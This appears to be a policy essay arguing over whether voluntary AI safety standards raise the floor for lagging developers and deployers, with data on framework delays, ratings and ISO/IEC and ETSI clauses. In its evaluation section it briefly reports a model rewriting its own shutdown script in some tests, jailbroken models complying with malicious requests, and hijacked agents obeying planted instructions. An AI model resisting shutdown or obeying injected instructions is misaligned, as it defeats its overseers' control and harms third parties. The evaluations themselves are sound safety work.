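# The floor-raising case for consensus AI standards

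## What consensus standards are and the argument that they raise the floor

A consensus standard is a document of rules or guidelines that interested parties agree on, not necessarily unanimously, through a recognised body's procedure. These standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join Wi-Fi networks and how companies protect their data. Since 2016, standards bodies have also been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI), on topics including vocabulary, bias and risk management. They are voluntary, though a law, contract or customer may give a company a reason to follow them.

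People who want AI to be safe disagree about whether developing consensus standards is worth the effort. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and their engineers work well ahead of anything a standards committee has agreed. Supporters of the floor-raising case accept this. They argue that even if standards never constrain those companies, they bring slower developers, smaller laboratories and businesses that build on other people's models up to a decent minimum, and give everyone common terms.

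### How a committee makes a standard

A standards body runs the process by which people agree on a standard. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI, and the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out by consensus and for repeated use rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, 2025, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*).

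Consensus standards exclude much of what people loosely call a standard. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, exclude products that became standard because nearly everyone used them, such as Nvidia's CUDA software for running AI on its chips. They also exclude the many published lists of AI principles, which name goals such as fairness and transparency but tell engineers little about what to do. A safety framework is not a consensus standard either. It is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, and the developer can rewrite it at will.

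Under the joint directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body such as the British Standards Institution. Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must approve it, and at least four or five of them must promise experts. Those experts, who sit in a personal capacity, write a working draft. National bodies then comment on it in one or more rounds, until the committee's chair finds a consensus. The draft then goes out for a 12-week vote and, if technical changes follow, a final six-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

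The directives define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The chair and the other committee officers decide whether opposition fits that description. They must hear it and try in good faith to resolve it, but nobody has a veto.

At their default lengths, the ballots and a single round of comments take 38 weeks, not counting drafting and revision. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though it can get one extension of up to 12 months. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent market needs, is quicker and requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. A committee can also list a technology that is "not yet sufficiently mature" as a preliminary item with no target dates. Once a standard is out, bodies generally review it at least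 once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British programme that follows this work. A procedure like this favours practices that a good part of an industry already accepts, which is the basis for both the case for AI standards and the main complaint against them.

Who takes part in drafting also matters. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) found that, of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into the ISO/IEC work on AI, and none sat on the British one. That finding is now out of date. The panel on AI standards in Digital Watch Observatory's *Setting the Rules* included OpenAI's AI standards lead and a Google DeepMind employee who works on standards. The leading organisations now employ people to follow standards, though job titles are weak evidence of how much these organisations shape the drafts.

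### How a voluntary text comes to bind

The procedure doesn't oblige anyone to follow the resulting standard, but a legislature can write a standard into law or attach a legal advantage to it, as the European Union does with harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Roberts and Ziosi note that standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC will work this way for the EU's AI Act.

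Buyers have a similar power. At the US Department of Defense, Cihon writes, a project manager cites a standard in the request for proposals, includes it in the contract, and later uses it to judge whether the contractor has delivered. Large companies do much the same with their suppliers. Certification, a third party's written finding that an organisation or product meets a standard, spares each buyer the work of checking for itself. A company that follows a recognised standard may also be better protected in a lawsuit and pay less for insurance.

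Trade law also encourages countries to adopt international standards, though less strongly. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member states to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. Cihon points out that the agreement covers only products and their related processes, so it would not spread a standard for basic AI research to other countries, and that it lets states depart from international standards for urgent reasons of safety or national security.

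### Why safety standards need outside pressure

Some standards spread without pressure, while others need enforcement. Cihon explains the difference with a typology that combines two distinctions. The first is between standards for products and standards for processes, meaning how an organisation does its work. The second is between network standards and enforced standards, which give companies different incentives. A company gains from following a network standard when others do too, as a telephone is worth more when it can call every other telephone. An enforced standard addresses harm to outsiders, such as pollution, and following it costs the company money while others benefit.

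| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Protocol for Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| Enforced | Paper from sustainable sources, with third-party certification (Forest Stewardship Council) | Functional safety of road vehicles over their life cycle (ISO 26262), which safety regulations require |

Safety standards for AI mostly belong in the lower row, where a company can gain by defecting. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two rival labs are each considering safety tests that cost 4. Each lab's tests are worth 3 to itself and 3 to its rival, because an accident at either lab would expose both to public distrust and new laws. If both labs test, each gains 6 and ends 2 ahead after the cost. If neither tests, both stay at 0. If only one tests, it ends at minus 1 while its rival gains 3. Whatever its rival does, a lab does better by 1 if it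 skips the tests, so neither tests and both end at 0 instead of 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the model that Cihon applies to such standards.

The solution is a benefit that only labs that comply can get. If a certificate brings in business worth 2 and only a lab that tests can get one, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. This fails if the certificate is worth less than 1, or if a lab can get it without testing. The example also omits harm to the public, which neither lab counts and which may be much larger than the labs' own gains and losses.

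The New York legislator Alex Bores writes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that when competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first, a company comes under pressure to do the same. An analysis in Lawfare describes this as a collective action problem, in which leading labs each keep sacrificing safety at the margin because they have no way to coordinate.

Which row a practice belongs in depends on incentives, though, and can change. Cihon places ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, among the network standards and treats it as a practice that firms adopt to be more competitive, even though a data leak harms outsiders. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs a process rather than how well a product must perform. ISO/IEC 42001 is its counterpart for AI. Whether AI safety practices can change rows in the same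 way depends on how closely they are tied to sales. Customers notice an unreliable chatbot and complain, but they can't see whether a lab tested an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. Cihon thought a safety standard for basic research and development was unlikely without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

### The argument, premise by premise

A company can be behind in capability or in safety, and the two are easy to confuse. A leading developer, or leader, is a company whose models are at or near the most capable in existence. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) also defines frontier models in relative terms, as the most advanced at a given time, so the group changes over time. A fast follower reaches the leaders' capabilities some months later. A laggard is a company whose safety practice is behind what is already known and used elsewhere, whatever its capabilities,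 so a leader can be a laggard and a tiny lab need not be one. A deployer, such as a hospital with a triage assistant or a bank with a chatbot, uses or sells a product built on someone else's model.

Baseline practice, the floor, is the least demanding safety practice found among the companies that matter for a given risk. It differs from risk to risk. For biased hiring software the relevant companies include thousands of deployers; for help with building a biological weapon they are the few developers whose models could give it. To raise the floor is to improve the practice at the bottom of the relevant group. The argument then runs:

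1. Useful safety practices already exist.
2. Many companies do not follow them.
3. A standard spreads them to those companies.
4. Those companies cause a material share of the risk.
5. So the standard is worthwhile even if no leader changes what it does.

The easiest part of the argument to support is that useful practices exist. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published policies covering, among other things, tests for severe risks and information security. But agreement among the policies does not make them good. According to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, even the newer and fuller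 frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. A standard could spread those gaps along with the useful practices. To test whether a current standard would raise the floor, we can read its clauses and ask what they would change at a smaller lab or a deployer.

On the second premise, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven developers from C+ down to F and warned of a widening gap with no common regulatory floor. The institute's December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) still found a group including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek substantially behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though some in that group had begun to improve. These grades cover large developers but not the small labs and deployers that the argument also concerns, so the first step in judging a standard is to find out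 who lags.

Most of the dispute about standards concerns the third premise. Cihon could point to nearly 40,000 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 159 countries in 2017, and to the spread of the environmental standard ISO 14001 among middling firms that did not compete on environmental performance. Certificate counts show that companies sought certification, but some may have adopted the standards only symbolically, obtaining the certificate or making the pledge and carrying on as before. Testing the premise requires examining why a lagging company would adopt a voluntary standard, what happened in other industries, from chemicals to aviation, and whether a shared vocabulary helps even where conduct stays the same.

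The fourth premise has the least evidence. Cihon wrote that numerous labs have advanced AI ambitions but no focus on safety, and Sexton holds that good regulation must also manage the risks of non-frontier AI. Neither estimates what share of the risk comes from such systems. Estimating it requires an explicit model of the sources of risk, including the leading developers.

Even if all four claims hold, the conclusion also requires that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Drafting takes up experts' time, and compliance costs money, which burdens small firms most. A higher floor might also change what the leaders do, for better or worse. The last step is therefore to examine the effect on leaders and new entrants. Mueller and Yoo fairly add that a standard should be compared with another arrangement that governments and companies could actually put in place, faults included, and not with an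 ideal regulator.

### Where the argument came from

Cihon, writing in 2019 as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, saw standards as a tool for governing AI research worldwide, not only for raising the floor. He sketched a scheme in which labs would obtain third-party certification for high-risk projects, perhaps with real-time monitoring of how researchers used large amounts of computing hardware. The floor-raising case grew out of his more modest proposal to write the best current practices, however tentative, into a checklist that researchers would complete before starting work. He thought such practices were an improvement over disregarding safety.

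Some years later, in a public comment on a new call for AI safety standards, he stressed that a key limitation of standards is their difficulty influencing "the vanguard". He saw them as most useful for spreading best practices from the vanguard, where those practices originate, to everyone else, which raises the safety floor. He thought this posed obvious challenges for anyone hoping to use standards on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He considered that use possible, but a departure from the usual path of standardisation. He presented raising the floor as a limitation at least as much as a merit, so people who cite it only as a merit leave out half of what he wrote. Roberts and Ziosi later reached a related view, that the traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" issues.

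Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, calls for raising the floor in his April 2025 essay *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. The essay responds to the idea, popularized by Anthropic, that by visibly putting safety first, a leading developer can turn safety into a competitive advantage and push its rivals to improve. Adler grants that this sometimes works. When a model behaves unreliably, customers complain and the company hurries to fix it. But he argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every relevant developer will adopt practices that are safe enough, a challenge he calls the adoption problem. His example is that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He concludes that a race to the top needs to be paired with a higher floor.

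Adler's argument supports voluntary standards less than its wording suggests. He worries about frontier developers and wants minimum practices because he doubts that competition will lead all of them to adopt such practices. He also stresses the need for regulation. Bores likewise has in mind a legal minimum, modeled on New York's cybersecurity rules. A voluntary standard that doesn't change what the leading developers do would not address either man's concern. Anyone who relies on their reasoning has to show that the standard will become legally binding, or that other companies' conduct matters enough by itself.

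### The reply

Critics dispute the fourth premise. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a system that escapes its developers' control, depend on capabilities that appear first in the leaders' models. A standard cannot cover such a capability when it first appears, because committees write down practices that others have already worked out. By the time a standard covers it, perhaps three years later, the leaders are building models with new dangers, and companies that were only months behind them have long since released models with the old ones. On this view, a standard that brings hundreds of small companies up to outdated practice barely changes the chance of catastrophe, and it occupies scarce experts who could have been focusing on the leaders.

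## Finding which AI companies fall below baseline practice

The critics accept that many companies lag behind baseline practice but dispute how much it matters. The claim that many lag still needs checking, because a standard aimed at laggards is wasted if there are few of them or if they lag on something it doesn't cover.

To find which companies fall below baseline practice, an evaluator first chooses a practice specific enough to date, such as publishing a safety framework. The evaluator lists the companies that matter for the risk before looking at what any of them does, so that the list doesn't favour the expected answer, and then records which companies follow the practice and since when. If the first company adopted the practice at time *t*₁ and company *i* at time *tᵢ*, company *i*'s delay is *tᵢ* − *t*₁. A company that hasn't adopted it by the time of the check, *T*, has a delay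 of at least *T* − *t*₁. The calculation must include such companies, because an average over adopters alone leaves out the slowest ones. The median is better suited to these open-ended delays than the average, since it depends only on the company in the middle when they are ranked by delay.

### How long companies took to publish a safety framework

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, and they make a convenient list. The institute picked them mainly because they have built models near the top of a public leaderboard, and it made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

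METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's framework, the first of its kind, to September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by August 2024, when METR compared the three. xAI had a draft by March 2025, when METR (2025) extended the comparison to nine more companies. By Adler's count, Meta's came 17 months after Anthropic's, in February 2025. DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published none by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence.

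| Company | Framework published | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | By August 2024 | 11 at most |
| Google DeepMind | By August 2024 | 11 at most |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | By March 2025 (draft) | 18 at most |
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | 39 |
| Z.ai | None by 3 June 2026 | 33 or more |
| Alibaba | None by 3 June 2026 | 33 or more |
| Mistral | None by 3 June 2026 | 33 or more |

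The median delay is 17 or 18 months, depending on exactly when xAI published its draft. The five American developers all published within 18 months of Anthropic, while the three Chinese developers and the French developer Mistral took at least 33 months. DeepSeek's delay of 39 months is also much longer than its lag in capability, which a US government evaluation of its V4 model put at about eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

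Signing safety commitments didn't quickly lead to published frameworks. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and Mistral both signed the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed them among the signatories without a framework, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and DeepSeek's policy followed two years later. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the number of companies with frameworks at 12 or more and noted that it had more than doubled during 2025. METR's list had already reached 12 by March, however, and had the same 12 names in December.

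A date in the table shows that a document exists but little about how strong it is. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), for example, DeepSeek's policy sorts each new model into one of three tiers in each of four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best downloadable model from any company is L1, and DeepSeek can release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best downloadable one is L2 and needs extra safeguards and an ethics committee's approval. A model that matches the leading closed models is L3, and DeepSeek will release its weights only after documenting a safety margin below its red lines.

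One strength of the policy is that DeepSeek commits to testing every model meant for download without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters aren't included with the weights. Its weaknesses are that it relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The tiers also depend on what rivals release, so if another company releases a more dangerous downloadable model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

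Anthropic, the first adopter, has also changed its framework. It issued version 3.0 in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has since urged it to reverse that version's retreat from its pledge to pause development. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. A shrinking delay between leaders and laggards can therefore mean that the leaders are doing less.

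### How far apart the ratings put companies

Ratings are meant to measure quality, which dates don't show. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, using absolute standards and their own weights. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, on a scale where an F is 0, a C is 2 and an A+ is 4.3.

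| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The scores support the premise that some large developers are far behind others. The low scorers include xAI, an American company that came seventh, so the split isn't simply between careful American companies and careless foreign ones. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so any list of the companies that are behind needs to be dated.

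The two right-hand columns rank the companies differently. Z.ai and Alibaba had no published framework, yet they did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which each had one. The current-harms grade draws on safety benchmarks, how well a model's safeguards resist tampering, and the company's record of incidents and military work. Although it mixes different things, it reflects what companies do more closely than a grade for their policies does.

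Disclosure affects the overall scores too. Five companies answered the institute's survey, and the four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the lowest scores. Perhaps companies with little to report stay silent, or perhaps silence lowers their scores. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its information-sharing domain includes one indicator for answering the survey and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. If we drop that domain and average the other five letter grades, the order stays the same except that Alibaba moves slightly ahead of Z.ai, so those two indicators don't determine the ranking.

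SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, looked only at safety frameworks but in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They then combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into a single imaginary framework, which scored 54%. This "peer ceiling" is probably the most useful number for judging a standard, because it measures how much a company could gain by copying what other companies have already committed to. The median company could triple its score, and even Anthropic, the highest scorer, could gain 20 points.

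How much companies could improve by copying each other varies by subject. In risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling was only 39%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A standard that collects the industry's best commitments could therefore improve governance a lot, but it could do less for risk analysis, where even the best frameworks fall well short of what older industries do.

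### What companies publish and what they do

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which they warn may not reflect practice. xAI shows how wide the difference can be. In a November 2025 summary of how companies were keeping their Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as published and substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. Reviewers for the July 2026 index saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision. xAI may have changed between the two assessments, but a company's description of itself is weak evidence either way. The November summary described the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear.

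Testing the models avoids some of this trouble. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has evaluated a series of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In one early evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation also covered agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had planted. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

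Later results were less uniform. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese downloadable models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found in joint tests that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, assisted with offensive cyber operations without any pushback.

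These tests are the best evidence that some followers fall below the leaders in conduct as well as paperwork. CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a competitor, which is a reason for other evaluators to repeat the work, though a gap of 94% to 8% is hard to attribute to bias. A bigger difficulty is that refusals matter less for a downloadable model because, as CAISI points out, people who run one on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however robust. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tested one of DeepSeek's models with and without the company's filters. ChinaTechNews reported that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. Baseline practice for these developers should therefore include what they do before release, such as testing the model without filters and deciding whether to publish the weights.

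For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Expressing the strength of safeguards as a price lets readers compare companies directly, and a company can't raise that price by rewriting a policy.

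Practice can also be better than the published record. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch. But the companies could have tested models in private, and the count goes back to 2021, before any company had a safety framework. To show that Chinese companies lag, SemiAnalysis would need the same count for American ones, and separating major releases from minor ones would help.

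Z.ai shows what a count of documents can miss. In August 2026, two months after the Future of Life Institute found that it had no framework, it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also described filters for risky requests and monitoring of the model's work. A company gives something up when it delays a release, so a delay is better evidence of concern for safety than a policy document. Chinese developers can also submit models to CAICT, a state-affiliated institute that tests them, issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The table of delays doesn't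 include this testing or any of Z.ai's measures.

### How the choice of practice decides who lags

Measuring how long other companies took to follow Anthropic on a practice it pioneered will show Anthropic in the lead. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy and now keeps the list of companies that have followed Anthropic. This isn't improper, but the practice suits companies that already have large safety teams and expect to explain themselves to the American and European public.

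Which companies lag depends on the practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators. A delay table for incident reporting might well put American companies at the bottom. Nearly all companies lag on practices from outside the AI industry. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

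The remedy is to rank the companies on several practices, including at least one that the leaders resist and one that they didn't invent. A company that ranks near the bottom every time can fairly be called a laggard. If the rankings change from one practice to the next, a standard has to be judged clause by clause, because each clause would require different companies to improve. On the evidence available as of mid-2026, DeepSeek and Mistral come closest to lagging across the board. Mistral got an F in five of the institute's six domains and DeepSeek got an F in four, and neither got above a D− in the rest. Z.ai and Alibaba are harder to place.

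### Whether known methods would have prevented recent incidents

A lag in practice matters more if it leads to harm. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt good practice. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up this set of research priorities around a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. If they are right, companies would prevent harm by adopting methods that already exist, without any new research.

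The contributors include people from leading developers, government institutes and universities, so their agreement carries some weight. But the executive summary doesn't count incidents or match any of them with the method that would have stopped it, so the support has to come from particular areas, and it varies between them. The contributors consider the science comparatively mature for sexual abuse imagery. Developers can filter such material out of training data, and the main barrier for detection tools is standardisation and adoption, so a standard could help spread useful methods.

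The same document is less encouraging about other harms. It reports that users can consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with advanced biological and chemical knowledge. It also treats the lasting removal of dangerous knowledge from downloadable models as a research problem, so lagging companies have no method to adopt yet. The CAISI results fall in between. American developers had clearly found ways to make a common jailbreak fail most of the time, and DeepSeek had not used them or had not used them well. But these were laboratory tests, which don't measure how many actual incidents better safeguards would have prevented.

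A proper test would start from a list of incidents that someone else had compiled. An incident would support the floor-raising case only if a specific method would probably have prevented the harm, another company was already using that method, and the company responsible was not. Reporting the share of incidents that meet all three conditions would be more precise than saying that "many" do.

### Deployers and small labs

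There is very little evidence about organisations below the large developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that more organisations were adopting responsible AI policies, but that progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI itself. It also found no settled answer on whether a system's developers or the organisations that buy it should be accountable. A deployer may therefore lack a practice because it assumes its supplier has handled it. Adopted policies also have all the weaknesses of published frameworks, because they too are documents.

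The closest thing to evidence about small labs is the lower end of SaferAI's ranking. Cohere, a smaller developer than the leaders, scored 8%. But Cohere had at least published a framework, and the sample excluded labs that never had. METR has drafted an example framework for developers below the frontier, so small labs that want one have a starting point. METR's list of 12 companies doesn't show how many small labs have a framework.

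Someone judging a standard for deployers may have to collect the evidence themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard would require hospitals to test an AI triage tool on their own patients' records before using it. An assessor picks 100 hospitals at random from those that use such tools and asks each for a dated record of the test. If all 100 reply and 40 have a record, the true share among all such hospitals is probably between 30% and 50%, so the standard could change practice at many of them. If only 70 reply and 40 of them have a record, the share within the sample could be as low as 40% or as high as 70%, depending on how many of the other 30 ran the test. The assessor should then follow up with those 30 before surveying more hospitals, because hospitals that don't reply may be less likely to have run the test. The four developers that didn't answer the Future of Life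 Institute's survey also received the institute's four lowest scores.

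## What current AI standards would change at a smaller lab or a deployer

Once an assessor knows which practice a group of companies lacks, they should check whether the standard would require it. The title is a poor guide, because a standard on AI risk management may require a company to do very little about any particular risk. The binding sentences often fill only a small share of the pages.

The quickest way to find a standard's requirements is to look at the verbs. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. For example, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires organisations that run an AI system to log what the system and its users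 do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. For each "shall", the reader should note who has to act, what record would prove that they did, and who decides whether the result is good enough.

### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, 2023) is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but that alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

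**Scope.** The company lists the issues that affect its work with AI, its role in relation to each system, and the people and organizations with an interest in the outcome. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. It then decides for itself what its management system covers. A lab might include its hosted chatbot and leave out the training and release of its models. The company must put the scope in writing, and anyone relying on a certificate should read it first.

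**Leadership.** Top managers must issue an AI policy, provide the resources, and make named roles responsible for meeting the standard and for reporting back on how the management system performs. The policy must commit the organization to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the management system continually, but it doesn't have to make any particular promise about safety.

**Risk assessment.** The company writes criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It identifies risks, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges their likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a method designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, and this requirement is probably an auditor's best ground for rejecting a careless assessment. The company then plans how to treat the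 risks, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

An **impact assessment** examines what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies in the place where people will use it. The company must document the findings and consider them in its risk assessment, but it can choose whether to show them to anyone else.

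**Controls.** A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives, by Mohandas's count. The headings in ISO/IEC's final draft include data quality, event logs, suppliers, incident reports and a channel for staff concerns. The company compares its controls with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. One permitted reason for leaving a control out is that the company's risk assessment found it unnecessary, so a weak assessment can leave the company with too few controls.

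Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* summarises the standard's last two clauses as requiring a company to monitor its system, run regular internal audits and management reviews, and correct any nonconformities. A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, and correcting it means removing the cause so that it doesn't happen again. For example, a hospital that skipped its planned monitoring of an AI tool would have a nonconformity, but a sick patient missed by the tool wouldn't automatically count as one.

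### What an auditor checks

Schellman, a firm that certifies companies, expects a client to have documented and followed a risk process, including comparing its risks with its own criteria. The auditor can therefore mainly hold the company to what it decided to do.

| Step | What an auditor can check | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A written scope exists and fits the company's role | Which products and teams it covers |
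| Leadership | Managers have issued a policy and assigned responsibilities | What the policy promises about safety |
| Risk assessment | Staff followed the method and compared each risk with the criteria | How much risk is acceptable |
| Impact assessment | A written assessment covers use, foreseeable misuse and context | What to do about the findings |
| Controls | Every inclusion or omission has a written reason | Which controls it needs |
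| Internal audit and correction | Audits took place, and staff dealt with the causes of failures | How deep the audits go |

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), is a separate standard for certifiers. It bars them from advising their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from doing those clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Audit teams need technical knowledge of AI, and they return for surveillance audits after the first certificate. These rules should make it harder for a company to pass with documents that nobody follows, but they don't allow the auditor to replace the company's risk criteria with better ones.

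### The risk guidance and the security baseline

ISO/IEC 23894, whose European edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), is far less demanding. It makes recommendations and sets no requirements, so a company can't fail it. Much of it refers to ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, and adds points specific to AI. The most useful of these for a laggard may be the advice to keep a documented inventory of every place where the organisation develops or uses AI. Under the guidance, the governing body, such as a board, sets the overall appetite for risk. The standard would give a company that has never assessed an AI system a method for doing so, but it wouldn't make an unwilling company assess its systems.

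The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, is more concrete. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own and withdraw anything that conflicts with it. It is based on an April 2025 technical specification that set out 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions (ETSI, 2025). The European standard keeps the 13 principles and assigns most duties by role.

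Developers must put every model through a security assessment before release. They must record where public training data came from, in case someone has planted malicious material in it, and publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let downloaders check that a file is authentic. System operators, the standard's term for organisations that deploy or maintain a system, must test it before deployment and tell users about its limitations and likely failures. Both must have a tested incident plan and publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. An outsider can check some of this without an audit, for example by looking for a hash on the download page.

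The standard also has weaknesses. Operators choose their controls based partly on cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", and ETSI notes that some developer provisions are less applicable to open-source models. The standard is also about protecting AI systems from attack, so a model that readily helps its user attack somebody else's computers could still meet it.

### Two invented organisations

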